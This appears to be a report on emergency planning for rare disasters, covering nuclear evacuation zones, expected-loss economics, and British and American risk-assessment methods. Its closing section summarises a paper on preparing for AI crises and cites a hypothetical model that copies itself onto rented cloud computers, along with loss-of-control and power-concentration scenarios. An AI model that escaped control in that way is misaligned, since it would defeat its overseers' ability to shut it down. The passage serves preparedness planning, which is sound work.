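In September 2011 an expert committee of Japan's Central Disaster Management Council recommended that coastal authorities plan for tsunamis at two levels. Level 1 is a tsunami that a coast can expect every several decades to a century or so, and seawalls should keep it out. Level 2 is the largest possible tsunami, which may come once in several centuries or a thousand years. Walls high enough for Level 2 would cost too much, so the authorities use it to plan evacuation routes, refuge buildings and land use. The same council's 2006 report had relied on earthquakes that recurred in the historical record, which left out the earthquake that the research body had warned of off Fukushima.

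In 2014, Germany's Commission on Radiological Protection began advising planners to choose which accidents to prepare for more by their possible effects than by their likelihood, and to include a release on the scale of Fukushima. The radius of the evacuation zone grew from 10 to 20 km. The commission wanted the innermost 5 km evacuated within six hours of the alert and the rest within 24. As the Citizens Environmental Alliance reports, it also recommended preparing to monitor radiation out to 100 km and planning to supply iodine tablets to children and pregnant women throughout the country. Two years later, Belgium's Superior Health Council asked its government to consider large releases that earlier plans had ignored.

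In October 2014, WENRA and HERCA, the associations of Europe's nuclear regulators and radiation protection authorities, jointly judged that an accident like Fukushima would require evacuation to about 20 km and sheltering to about 100 km. Campaigners in Ontario cite those distances in support of a 20 km evacuation zone, but the regulators recommended preparing evacuation only to 5 km, and sheltering and iodine tablets to 20 km. They also wanted countries to have a general strategy for extending evacuation to 20 km, and sheltering and iodine tablets to 100 km, if necessary.

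The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standard GSR Part 7 (2015) applies more widely. It requires governments to ensure that hazard assessments consider "events of very low probability and events not considered in the design", as well as emergencies that coincide with a disaster such as an earthquake. A rule like the one in the fusion guidance, which excludes every severe accident with an external cause, would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. But a government can consider an event and still prepare very little for it, because the standard also requires preparations to match the hazard.

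Plans for the plants themselves also became broader. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Accident Management Insights after the Fukushima Daiichi NPP Accident* (2014) recommends that operators prepare for any accident that could release radioactive material, and concentrate on those beyond the design basis. They should assume that several reactors may fail together, that roads and communications may be down, and that the emergency may last for months. (Ho Nieh, who now chairs the NRC, led the task group.)

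### Small chances of ten-trillion-dollar losses

The sociologist Lee Clarke, in *Worst Cases* (2006), defends what he calls possibilistic thinking. This means asking, for example, what would happen if a reactor melted down, including who would be in danger and what they would need. Clarke wants planners to combine this with probabilistic thinking, which means asking how likely a meltdown is, because he thinks people too easily treat a very low probability as a reason to stop thinking about the consequences. His advice helps planners decide what to study, but it is much less useful for deciding what to buy, since far more disasters are possible than any county could prepare for.

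In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, a federal judge known for applying economics to law, considered how much to spend on guarding against rare catastrophes. One of his examples was a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, New York, which some suggested might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered low, and assumed a one-in-ten-million chance of this disaster each year. The expected loss was then $60 million a year, enough to affect whether the accelerator was worth running.

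The break-even rule from the previous section, under which a plan is worth up to $p \times L$ a year, gives similar results. Suppose the disaster now costs $10 trillion. For comparison, in January 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected Covid-19 to cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024.

| Yearly chance | Plan avoids 1% of the loss | Plan avoids 10% | Plan avoids all of it |
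|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |

For the $100 billion reactor accident, a plan that avoided a tenth of the loss was worth only $10,000 a year at a probability of one in a million. At $10 trillion, the same plan is worth $1 million a year, which would pay for several planners, a stockpile and regular exercises. But the share of the loss a plan can avoid (the columns) matters as much as the size of the loss (the rows), so a plan that could do almost nothing about a catastrophe isn't worth much, however large the loss.

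Posner knew many of his probabilities were guesses, so he also suggested running the calculation backwards. Dividing what a government spends each year on preventing a disaster by the size of the loss gives the yearly probability that would justify the spending. A government that spends $1 million a year to prevent a $10 trillion loss is acting as if the yearly chance were about one in 10 million. If its scientists think the chance is closer to one in 10,000, it is probably spending far too little.

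### Fat tails and Weitzman's theorem

Whether the worst cases cause most of the expected harm depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they become larger. For some hazards the chance that a loss exceeds $x$ roughly follows a power law:

$$P(\text{loss} > x) = \left(\frac{k}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest loss that the law covers. If losses are grouped into tenfold bands, such as $1 billion to $10 billion and $10 billion to $100 billion, each band contributes $10^{1-\alpha}$ times as much expected loss as the band below it. When $\alpha$ is 1.5, each band contributes about a third as much, and a planner can ignore the largest disasters fairly safely. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, each contributes about three times as much, and the largest disasters account for most of the expected loss. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), estimated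 an $\alpha$ below 1 for deaths in historical epidemics, though the estimate depends heavily on a few very old and uncertain death tolls.

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a more radical conclusion in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Let $C$ be society's future consumption as a share of today's. An extra dollar helps people more when they are poor, and economists often assume that its value is proportional to $C^{-\eta}$. With $\eta = 2$, halving consumption makes the extra dollar worth four times as much. The value today of making sure that people have one more dollar in the future is then proportional to

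$$E\left[C^{-\eta}\right] = E\left[e^{-\eta y}\right], \qquad y = \ln C$$

If $y$ follows a normal distribution with a known spread, this average is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from limited data. Weitzman showed that allowing for their uncertainty produces a distribution with fat tails, in which the probability of a collapse in $y$ shrinks only as a power of its size. The value of the extra dollar grows exponentially as $y$ falls, which is faster than the probability shrinks. The average is therefore infinite, and almost any sacrifice to insure against the worst outcomes appears worthwhile.

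The theorem depends on the assumption that an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. William Nordhaus, in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), objected that the result holds only under special conditions like this one. People with such preferences would give up nearly everything to remove a trillion-to-one chance of ruin, and nobody behaves like that. Weitzman himself limited how bad the worst outcome could be, which makes the answer finite. But the answer then depends heavily on the limit, and he had no good data for choosing it.

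For emergency planners, the theorem is mostly a warning that an expected-loss calculation can be too low by a large factor if it leaves out extreme outcomes or assumes that analysts know their probabilities precisely. It doesn't imply that planners should spend without limit, particularly on plans that would fail in those outcomes anyway.

### The House of Lords report

British planners use a compromise called the reasonable worst-case scenario, which lies between the most likely form of a disaster and the worst possible one. Departments write one for each risk in the National Security Risk Assessment, which had about 130 risks in 2019. They score each scenario's likelihood and impact from one to five, and each step means a tenfold increase.

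The House of Lords committee found this system biased against unlikely, severe events. Departments judged likelihood over only the next two years, which made any rare disaster look negligible. For many risks the estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten or more, so the scores could give false confidence. The biosecurity expert Piers Millett told the committee that people focus on likelihood and forget that some very rare events would do too much harm to ignore.

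Covid-19 exposed a different weakness, because planners had rated the hazard as likely but prepared for a mild version of it. The government's 2017 public risk register gave pandemic influenza and new infectious diseases the same likelihood score, four out of five. But it allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from influenza and only "up to 100 fatalities" from a new disease such as a coronavirus. When the Lords debated the committee's report in January 2023, its chairman put the actual toll at about 211,000, according to Parallel Parliament (2023).

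A more severe scenario would not have been enough by itself. The UK already had one for influenza, and a 2016 exercise showed that the country's plans were inadequate for it. According to the committee, the government had not implemented the main lessons before Covid-19 arrived.

The committee recommended assessing risks over five years, with a 15-year assessment for unlikely ones. It wanted several scenarios for any disaster that could take different forms, a score for the country's vulnerability, and an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience to audit the plans. It put more emphasis on general resilience and did not ask for a worst-case plan for every hazard.

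The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) agreed with the "spirit" of the report, accepted many recommendations and rejected two. Ministers postponed a decision on the independent office until other reviews had finished. They supported investment in resilience in principle but did not commit to the spending target the committee had requested. By January 2023 the government had created a resilience directorate in the Cabinet Office, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). Its 2023 National Risk Register also extended the assessment period to five years, except for malicious risks such as terrorism.

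### How bad is the worst case?

Critics of worst-case planning point out that it is always possible to imagine a worse case. A county that has planned for a meltdown at one reactor could plan for meltdowns at two, then add a snowstorm, then a bus drivers' strike. Each plan costs more than the last, and the concept of a worst case provides no rule for when to stop adding to it.

Defenders reply that physical limits or a named reference event can define the worst case. A reactor can't release more radioactive iodine than it contains, and a fault's length limits the size of the earthquake it can produce. Where the physical limit is unhelpful, planners can use a past disaster, as the Ontario campaigners do with Fukushima. Nobody can dismiss such an event as impossible, and there are records of how far the contamination spread and how long people stayed away.

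This works reasonably well for reactors, but a physical limit can be too extreme to plan around. In 2012 the Japanese government estimated that the largest tsunami from the Nankai Trough, off the country's southern coast, would reach 34 metres at the small town of Kuroshio. Some older residents decided not to try to escape, and the town had to persuade them that evacuation was still worthwhile.

Experts can also put the limit too low. In 2002, the research body warned of a magnitude 8.2 earthquake, which TEPCO considered too speculative to design for. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake releases about 16 times as much energy.

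A reference event has a similar weakness, because it is only the worst disaster so far. TEPCO's original design basis was a reference event, the 1960 tsunami from Chile, and the 2011 wave was about four times as high. The same event could also do more damage elsewhere. During the Fukushima accident, the wind carried much of the radioactive material over the Pacific, but the same release upwind of Toronto could expose far more people.

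Some hazards have neither kind of limit. For an engineered pathogen, the only firm upper bound on deaths is the number of people alive, and for a loss of control over an AI system, there is no past catastrophe to use as a reference event. Planners for these hazards have to choose the severity by judgement, so they can be suspected of picking a convenient number, just like the people who set thresholds.

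Even if a county faced ten hazards and each had a well-defined worst case, it probably couldn't afford detailed plans for all ten. To decide which to prepare for first, the county planner needs at least a rough idea of how likely each one is.

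## Planning in less detail as probability falls

A county planner with a rough idea of how likely each disaster is can prepare for rare accidents in less detail instead of leaving them out of the planning basis. For the flood, the planner could put buses on contract and hold a yearly exercise. For the reactor accident, the planner could list reception centres and name an official to keep the list up to date.

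Most countries' radiation rules draw on the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection. In its Publication 109, as paraphrased by the Government of Ontario, the commission advises basing emergency plans on a wide range of accidents and planning in less detail for the less probable ones.

The break-even rule gives this some support. Each measure has its own threshold, $C/L$, and as the probability falls the measures drop out of the plan one at a time. With invented figures:

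| Measure | Yearly cost | Loss avoided | Worth buying if the yearly chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of extra reception centres | $2,000 | $1 billion | 1 in 500,000 |
| Yearly exercise | $50,000 | $1 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| Buses on call | $500,000 | $2 billion | 1 in 4,000 |

For an accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the planner should pay for the list and the exercise but not the buses. At 1 in 100,000, only the list is worth its cost, and at 1 in 1,000,000, no measure is. A graded plan therefore still has a cut-off probability, below which even the cheapest useful measure costs too much.

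### How the United States arrived at ten miles

In 1974 the NRC told state and local governments that they could reasonably prepare for accidents up to the worst design-basis accident. It added that such plans would also give significant protection in worse accidents. A year later the government's Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability and consequences of core melts, and local officials couldn't tell how those accidents related to their plans. In 1976 a conference of state radiation officials asked the NRC to name the most severe accident they should plan for.

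The NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set up a joint task force that November. The ten-mile zone comes from its 1978 report, *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency*. The task force recommended distances, times and radioactive materials that would cover a range of accidents, rather than choosing a single accident, because accidents differ too much in what they release and when.

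The task force based the distances mainly on consequences, having rejected probability, risk and cost-effectiveness. Officials didn't use probability to plan for other hazards. No explicit rule required a response plan even where a severe flood was expected once a century. By the Reactor Safety Study's figures, society tolerated much more probable events of similar severity without special planning, so a consistent probability test might have ended reactor planning altogether. Basing the distances on risk would have required the task force to decide what risk was acceptable, which it thought was outside its remit. It couldn't judge cost-effectiveness because nobody knew what the plans cost or, without an accident, what they were worth.

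The task force recommended planning for severe reactor accidents even though it judged them at least 100 times less likely than the hurricanes and tornadoes that states prepared for.

The task force first calculated doses from design-basis accidents, using safety reports covering 129 reactors and assuming weather bad enough that doses would be higher only 5% of the time. It compared the results with the EPA's protective action guides, the doses at which officials should consider measures such as evacuation. The guides were then 1 to 5 rem to the whole body and 5 to 25 rem to the thyroid. At ten miles, the calculated dose for the typical reactor was about 0.1 rem to the whole body and 4 rem to the thyroid over two hours. About 30% of reactors exceeded the lower thyroid guide at that distance, and none exceeded the upper one.

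The next group was the "Class 9" accidents, the regulators' term for those in which the core melted, the containment failed, or both. In the milder kind, the molten core melts down through the containment and releases thousands of curies (a unit of radioactivity). In the worst kind, the containment bursts and releases hundreds of millions. The task force plotted how the chance of receiving various doses changed with distance, given that a core had melted. The NRC and EPA report gives the percentages below for doses above the guides. The last column multiplies them by the Reactor Safety Study's core-melt frequency of one in 20,000 a year.

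| Distance | Chance of exceeding the guides, given a core melt | Yearly chance per reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 miles | 70% | 1 in 29,000 |
| 5 miles | 40% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10 miles | 30% | 1 in 67,000 |

(The report prints one in 50,000 for ten miles, which is the right figure for five. The slip is small beside the uncertainty in the core-melt frequency.)

After a core melt, the chance of a guide-level dose falls only from 40% at five miles to 30% at ten, so these figures give no particular reason to end the zone at ten miles. Nearly a third of core melts would call for protective action beyond it. Doses large enough to cause illness or death within weeks do become much rarer at about ten miles. All the curves assume that people do nothing to protect themselves and that the wind never shifts, which probably exaggerates the doses far away.

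A companion study of sheltering and evacuation in the worst releases gives a better argument for the boundary. Most of the early deaths occurred within about ten miles. Inside five miles, evacuation saved more people than sheltering if it started quickly, and a delay of an hour or less brought early deaths and injuries close to zero. Beyond ten miles, whether people sheltered or left, and how fast they did it, made little difference to early deaths and injuries. Detailed planning mostly makes the response faster, so it makes sense to concentrate it where speed saves lives. But the study counted only early deaths and injuries, and faster action farther out might still prevent some later cancers.

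The 50-mile zone is for food, particularly milk. Cows grazing on contaminated grass concentrate radioactive iodine in their milk, so an infant can get a dangerous thyroid dose from milk in places where breathing the air is fairly safe. If the core melted, the chance of a 10 rem thyroid dose through milk was about 80% at ten miles and 40% at 25. Under the 10 rem guide then in force, 25 miles would have been enough. The task force chose 50 because it expected another agency to issue a new guide that lowered the threshold for protecting milk to about 1.5 rem.

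Even inside ten miles, the task force envisioned fairly modest plans. It recommended no special stockpiles of decontamination equipment for the public, no fallout shelters, no special medical provisions and no public participation in exercises. Beyond ten miles, officials would act ad hoc, using the same reasoning as inside that distance, and federal agencies would send help. The task force opposed writing specific plans for the most severe and improbable accidents. It wanted planners to judge whether "plans based primarily on smaller accidents can be expanded to cope with larger events".

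The argument for planning in less detail as probability falls depends on that expansion. The task force's main evidence for it was that responders had reduced harm in chemical releases and dam failures even without a plan. It estimated about a 1% chance that any American plan would have to be extended beyond its zones in the next 500 reactor-years. At the same frequency, the chance is about 6% for 100 reactors over 40 years.

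### Ontario's four zones

Ontario's 2017 plan sets different levels of planning for different zones around the reactor. In the innermost zone, which extends about 3 km, officials order protective actions by default, based on conditions in the plant. The detailed and contingency zones described earlier end at 10 and 20 km, and an ingestion zone for protecting food and water extends to 50 km. In 2019 Britain adopted a similar split between a detailed emergency planning zone and, beyond it, an outline planning zone for more severe but less likely emergencies.

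The province's numbers come from the station blackout that the first section described, with only the first of three releases counted. Government scientists ran two computer models of how the release would spread. One follows puffs of contaminated air and the other follows particles. They compared the results with Canadian trigger doses in millisieverts (mSv), ten of which make one rem. The Government of Ontario reports these distances:

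| Measure, trigger dose and model | Adult, mean | Adult, highest | Five-year-old, mean | Five-year-old, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation, 100 mSv, puff model | 2 km | 4 km | 3 km | 6 km |
| Evacuation, 100 mSv, particle model | under 1 km | under 1 km | under 1 km | under 1 km |
| Iodine tablets, 50 mSv to the thyroid, particle model | 7 km | 33 km | 21 km | 63 km |

The province based the size of the detailed zone on how far from the plant evacuation would be needed. The most pessimistic estimate of that distance is 6 km, which leaves a 4 km margin inside the 10 km boundary. If the province had based the size on where people would need iodine tablets, the same release could have justified a radius anywhere from 7 to 63 km.

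The adult tablet distance is 7 km using the mean dose and 33 km using the highest. The mean averages all the doses at a given distance, while the highest is closer to what someone directly under the plume would receive. Since a plume exposes some people heavily and misses others, the mean can be low even when a few villages need help. Using a child's dose instead of an adult's nearly doubles the larger distance. For evacuation, the choice of model matters most, because the distance for children is 6 km in one model and less than 1 km in the other.

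The province published no distances for all three releases together, but the task force's work allows a rough estimate. It found that, if the wind holds steady, dose falls with distance $r$ roughly as $r^{-a}$, where $a$ is between 1.5 and 3 depending on the weather. A release $k$ times as large therefore reaches any given dose at

$$r_{\text{new}} = r \times k^{1/a}$$

If the second and third releases were each as large as the first ($k = 3$), the highest evacuation distance would grow from 6 km to between 9 and 12 km for a five-year-old, and from 4 km to between 6 and 8 km for an adult. The detailed zone might then be slightly too small for children. These estimates probably overstate the effect, because the wind would probably change between releases and the original scenario already ignored emergency equipment added after Fukushima.

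Lowering the trigger dose has the same effect in the formula as enlarging the release, and here the trigger dose matters more. American guidance calls for evacuation or sheltering starting at 10 mSv, a tenth of Ontario's evacuation trigger. With $k = 10$, the adult distance becomes roughly 9 to 19 km. Much of the difference between a 10 km zone and the 20 km zone that campaigners asked for in Ontario's consultation could therefore come from the trigger dose, even if everyone agreed on which accidents to plan for.

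Some of Ontario's other boundaries had little to do with modelled doses. At Chalk River, a research site, the studies found no accident that would require evacuation beyond the site. In one accident with a yearly chance of less than one in a million, the thyroid dose 9 km away was about a sixtieth of the level at which people are advised to take iodine tablets. The site's detailed planning zone nevertheless extended 9 km, partly for consistency with other sites and partly because the old zone had been 10 km.

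Ontario's detailed planning zone for the Fermi 2 reactor in Michigan used to extend between 16 and 23 km. By 2017 the province no longer knew the exact reason, only that the zone's shape was related to three towns that had since merged. It cut the zone to 16 km to match the ten-mile zone used in the United States.

### The 2025 method

The 2025 plan keeps the four kinds of zone but replaces the single blackout study with a standard method that works for any type of reactor, including small ones not yet built in Ontario. Analysts apply the method to a particular technology and site, and the province uses the results to decide on zone sizes and preparations. It then draws the boundaries in a separate plan for each site. According to the Government of Ontario's *Annex M. Emergency planning zones*, the province also considers municipal borders, First Nation communities, roads and geography when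 it draws them.

Calculating for each site should fix a weakness of the 2017 basis and give more accurate results. Bruce Power (2021), which operates one of the province's large stations, pointed out that earlier analyses relied mainly on accidents that were either generic or specific to the Darlington station.

But it also makes the result depend more on the people who run the calculation. The Government of Ontario says that experts from the two main operators, the Chalk River laboratories, a private nuclear company and its own emergency agency developed the new study, then peer-reviewed and endorsed it themselves. The province presents the plan as support for building reactors anywhere in Ontario. The study may be sound, but a review by people who had no part in it would be more convincing.

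### When the zone shrinks to the fence

American rules for small and novel reactors let the applicant calculate the emergency planning zone. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors* (2023) explains how to comply with the regulation, 10 CFR 50.160. The zone is the area where someone could receive more than 1 rem in the 96 hours after a release begins and where officials would need prompt protective measures planned in advance. If no place off the site meets both conditions, no off-site zone is necessary.

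An applicant first chooses the accidents and estimates what each would release. It then models the weather, the spread of the plume and the doses, assuming that nobody shelters or leaves. Finally, it combines the accidents according to their frequencies. Probability therefore affects both the last step and the first, where the applicant may leave out an accident as too unlikely. As a safeguard in the first step, the NRC says the applicant should consider including an accident if the average estimate of its frequency is below the cut-off but the upper end of the uncertainty range is above it.

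An applicant can also leave out an accident because it unfolds slowly. The guide's example comes from a 1988 rule on low-power testing, in which the NRC judged that ten hours was enough for local officials to organise a response they had not planned in advance. This reasoning applies the companion study's finding about speed to time instead of distance. It also assumes that officials will start work when the ten hours begin.

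The NRC requires no food zone for these reactors either. It reasons that federal and state teams have become much better since the 1970s at finding contaminated food and removing it from sale. Emergency plans must still describe the resources available for doing so.

Planning for the public changes when the emergency planning zone ends at the site fence. *Beyond EPZs* (Lebel and Hummel, 2025) contrasts proactive responses with reactive ones, in which measured radiation levels are the main trigger for action. A reactive response avoids evacuating people unnecessarily, but it requires instruments in the right places and people ready to act on the readings.

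Taiwan sets the size of its planning zones with numerical limits on dose and probability. Outside the zone, a design-basis accident must not give anyone a dose above the evacuation level, which is 50 to 100 mSv. For severe accidents, the yearly chance of exceeding that level must be below 3 in 100,000, and the yearly chance of exceeding a dangerous dose of 2,000 mSv (200 rem) must be below a tenth of that, or 3 in a million. On the American figures from 1978, the limit of 3 in 100,000 alone would put the boundary between two and five miles out.

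In practice, these criteria can act as a probability cut-off. In *Evaluation of the Emergency Planning Zone for Nuclear Power Plant*, Yu, Chiu and colleagues (2026) applied them to Chinshan, a closed Taiwanese plant that still has fuel in its reactors because its storage pool is too full. They assumed very unfavourable conditions for people downwind: almost still air drifting steadily south, no rain, and nobody leaving for seven days. If the accident happened, a dose of more than 2,000 mSv was nearly certain. But its estimated chance was only 1.91 in a million per year, so Chinshan met every criterion at 0.5 km, the nearest distance the team calculated.

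The severity of the accident could not have changed that result. The criterion for the higher dose has the form

$$f \times P(\text{dose} > 2{,}000 \text{ mSv} \mid \text{accident}) < 3 \times 10^{-6}$$

where $f$ is the yearly frequency of the accident. The conditional probability can't exceed 1, so any plant whose $f$ is below 3 in a million passes at every distance, however lethal the release. If the estimate of $f$ were 60% higher, Chinshan would fail at 0.5 km, and would keep failing as far downwind as a dose of 2,000 mSv remained nearly certain. An uncertain frequency estimate shouldn't make that much difference to a planning zone.

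Yu and colleagues concluded that Chinshan's existing 8 km zone is conservative enough, and they didn't propose shrinking it. The release in this accident would start more than 57 hours after the accident began, which is a better reason to worry less about it but isn't part of the criteria. Under the American approach, that delay might justify leaving the accident out without relying on an estimate of one in a million.

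| Scheme | Dose that sets the zone | How probability enters | Resulting zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, large reactors | 10 to 50 mSv, and doses causing early illness | By judgement, after assuming a core melt | About 10 miles (16 km) |
| Ontario, 2017 | 100 mSv | Through the choice of scenario | 10 km detailed, then contingency to 20 km |
| US, small and novel reactors | 10 mSv over 96 hours | Applicants may drop unlikely accidents | Calculated for each site, possibly none off-site |
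| Taiwan | 50 to 100 mSv, and 2,000 mSv | Yearly limits for each dose | 8 km at present |

### What the lighter tier actually receives

A planner can satisfy the graded principle while doing almost nothing about rare accidents. Publication 109 says that plans should be less detailed for less probable accidents, but not how much less. If one accident is ten times less likely than another, one government could prepare half as much for it, another could give it a single paragraph, and both could claim to follow Publication 109. With a numerical cut-off, residents can at least check whether an accident's probability is above or below it.

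Ontario's paraphrase of the principle also mentions probability but not the size of the loss. A plan for a minor accident with a yearly chance of one in 1,000 might avoid 10 million dollars of damage, while a plan for a terrible accident with a yearly chance of one in 100,000 might avoid 10 billion. Based on probability alone, the minor accident would get the more detailed plan, but the break-even rule justifies spending up to 10,000 dollars a year on that plan and up to 100,000 on the plan for the terrible accident.

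The American approach to grading avoids some of this. Smith describes it as matching the requirements to several factors, including the size of the hazard and the type of facility. These factors are a good reason to give a research reactor a smaller zone than a power station, but they don't justify neglecting the worst accident at the power station.

Defenders of grading can answer that detailed plans are meant to be extended, and geometry partly supports this. A plume usually affects only part of the surrounding area, and a quarter of a circle with a radius of 20 km has the same area as a whole circle with a radius of 10 km. If people were spread evenly, a county that could evacuate everyone within 10 km could instead evacuate a 90-degree wedge out to 20 km. It wouldn't have enough buses to evacuate the whole 20 km circle, which has four times the area of the 10 km one.

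A larger accident, however, may take away some of the resources in the detailed plan. Reception centres 15 km from the reactor are useful when the evacuation stops at 10 km, but they might lie under the plume when it has to go farther. A city just outside the detailed zone would also add more evacuees than the planned resources could handle. Evidence from real emergencies and exercises is needed to judge whether responses have been extended this far in practice.

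One way to test a lighter tier is to ask what would be lost if officials deleted it from the plan. In Ontario, they would lose the population estimates, monitoring arrangements and notes on response centres described earlier, which would be a small loss. Iodine tablets would still be available well beyond 10 km because of separate federal requirements. Around large American reactors, the 1978 task force left protection from the plume beyond ten miles to ad hoc decisions, so there was no lighter tier to delete. The NRC's 2026 proposal would require plans to describe suitable actions beyond that distance, though a description alone would not provide the buses needed for an evacuation.

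## Planning for capabilities instead of particular scenarios

Buses on call could carry people away from a flood, a chemical spill or a damaged reactor. A planner who works through the hazards one at a time gives the bus contract credit for only one of them. For a measure that helps in several kinds of disaster, the break-even rule becomes

$$p_1L_1 + p_2L_2 + \dots + p_nL_n > C$$

where each term covers one disaster. With invented figures for a contract that costs $500,000 a year:

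| Hazard | Yearly chance | Loss the buses would avoid | Justified yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 1 in 30 | $12 million | $400,000 |
| Chemical spill | 1 in 2 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Reactor accident | 1 in 10,000 | $2 billion | $200,000 |

None of the three hazards justifies the contract alone, but floods and spills together justify $600,000 a year. The planner can sign the contract without deciding whether the reactor accident belongs in the planning basis or whether one in 10,000 is the right estimate.

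Capability-based planning applies this reasoning to the whole plan. Its advocates would spend first on abilities that many emergencies need, such as communication, backup power, extra hospital capacity at short notice, and the legal authority to act. A hospital generator works equally well whether a storm or a cyber attack cut the power, so it matters less which rare events the plan includes. The UK Government, in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), says it prepares for consequences that many risks share because it can't predict perfectly how any of them will unfold.

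### How American communities set their targets

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has published a method of this kind since 2012. The current instructions are the third edition of FEMA's *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) and Stakeholder Preparedness Review* (2018). States, territories, tribes and urban areas that receive federal preparedness grants must report their capabilities every year. FEMA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in February, proposed to continue the reporting unchanged.

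A community first lists the threats and hazards that could affect it, drawing on experience, forecasts and expert advice. It then describes each one in a specific setting, such as a flood on a winter night in a particular valley, and estimates the impacts. Finally, it uses these estimates to set targets for its "core capabilities", which are standard tasks such as sheltering people. A target might be to shelter 40,000 people within 24 hours.

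The test for getting onto the list is unusual. According to Bay Area UASI, a regional security programme around San Francisco, communities include only threats that challenge at least one core capability more than any other incident would. If $d_{c,s}$ is how much of capability $c$ the community would need in scenario $s$, the target is

$$T_c = \max_s d_{c,s}$$

and a scenario belongs on the list only if it sets the maximum for some capability. Suppose that the county's flood would drive 3,000 people from their homes and the reactor accident 40,000. The reactor accident sets the target for shelter, and the flood stays on the list because it sets the target for rescuing people from water. A smaller flood sets no target, so the planner leaves it out, even though it is much more likely than the reactor accident.

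The test sets no minimum probability or time horizon, but likelihood can still matter informally. *Improving Assessments in Emergency Management* (Barnosky, Lauland and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as geared to likely hazards that stress a community's capabilities. An official who thinks a meltdown is too unlikely could leave it off the list.

After setting targets, the community measures its capabilities against them. In FEMA's *National Risk and Capability Assessment*, communities report the capability they lost, sustained or built over the past year, and their gaps in planning, organisation, equipment, training and exercises. A county that aims to shelter 40,000 people but has room for 5,000 would report a gap of 35,000 and explain how it planned to close the gap.

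Barnosky and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, reviewed the process for FEMA and heard from 259 people in interviews and listening sessions. FEMA staff told them that many communities supply solid data, but that a significant proportion guess or even manipulate their figures. State and local officials often said they used the assessment only to secure grants, although a FEMA survey had found broad use in planning and exercises. The gaps that states reported had little in common with those of their own high-risk cities, so a state could be buying equipment that its largest city doesn't need. The review also found that FEMA had not designed the process to anticipate events unlike those of the past, which is a serious limitation if the purpose is to prepare for rare events.

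### From reasonable worst cases to common assumptions in Britain

The British government also starts from single scenarios, the reasonable worst cases in its National Security Risk Assessment, but it formally includes likelihood in its method. The assessment is classified, but its public edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. It contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, all of which the government considers realistic and serious enough to have a national impact.

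Officials score each risk's likelihood over five years, or over two for malicious risks such as cyber attacks, which can change faster:

| Score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 1 | Under 0.2% |

A 0.2% chance over five years is about one in 2,500 a year. An accident with a yearly chance of one in 10,000 therefore gets the same score as one with a yearly chance of one in 10 million, although the first is a thousand times more likely.

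The published scale sets no minimum likelihood, but earlier internal rules did. Under criteria released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a hazard qualified only if it had at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years, or roughly 1 in 100,000 a year. A malicious threat qualified only if there was credible intelligence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out. A later method document, also released by the Inquiry, allowed officials to exclude a risk if it had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening over one to two years, lacked evidence, or resembled a likelier risk. Because the current assessment is classified, outsiders can't tell whether it still sets a minimum.

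Dropping a risk that resembles a likelier one makes sense if the list exists to show what the country must be able to do. The UK's national risk assessment is meant to be a representative set of risks, not a complete one, and a "cause-agnostic" basis for planning, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. Its scenarios inform the National Resilience Planning Assumptions, which departments use as a common standard. Officials then assess how ready the government is to meet them across 23 response capabilities. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that a dedicated team challenged this readiness assessment for the first time in 2026. The readiness assessment is internal, so the public can't check how large the remaining gaps are.

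This approach can fail if the chosen scenario is not representative. Before Covid-19, British planners expected their influenza arrangements to overlap with those for other respiratory diseases. The Cabinet Office says that pandemic planning now covers all five routes of transmission. It is also reviewing whether to use several scenarios for a single risk, with changes due from 2027.

### A scenario library for AI crises

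In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues apply the approach to catastrophic AI incidents. They argue that governments can't rank these by likelihood, because experts disagree by orders of magnitude about when advanced AI will arrive. Governments can still work out what a response would require without estimating how likely an incident is. For example, officials can ask who would detect an unreleased model that had copied itself onto rented cloud computers, which agency would take charge and what legal powers would let that agency shut the computers down.

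The paper says the British assessment excludes risks of this kind by design, because it sets a minimum likelihood and looks only two years ahead. The two-year figure is out of date for accidents, which the 2026 register assesses over five years. But the register still treats AI as a chronic risk, a slow, continuing problem that the government analyses separately from sudden emergencies.

The first step of the method is to build a library of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes of crisis and varied each along three yes-or-no axes:

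| Class | What varies |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread; whether the harm is tangible; whether AI has started improving itself recursively |
| Power concentration (AI gives a few people outsized control) | Whether anyone intends the outcome; whether the actor has authority to use the AI this way; whether the AI acts without human approval |
| AI with biology | Intent; authority; concentration of access |
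| AI with cyber | Intent; concentration of access; whether the AI acts without human approval |

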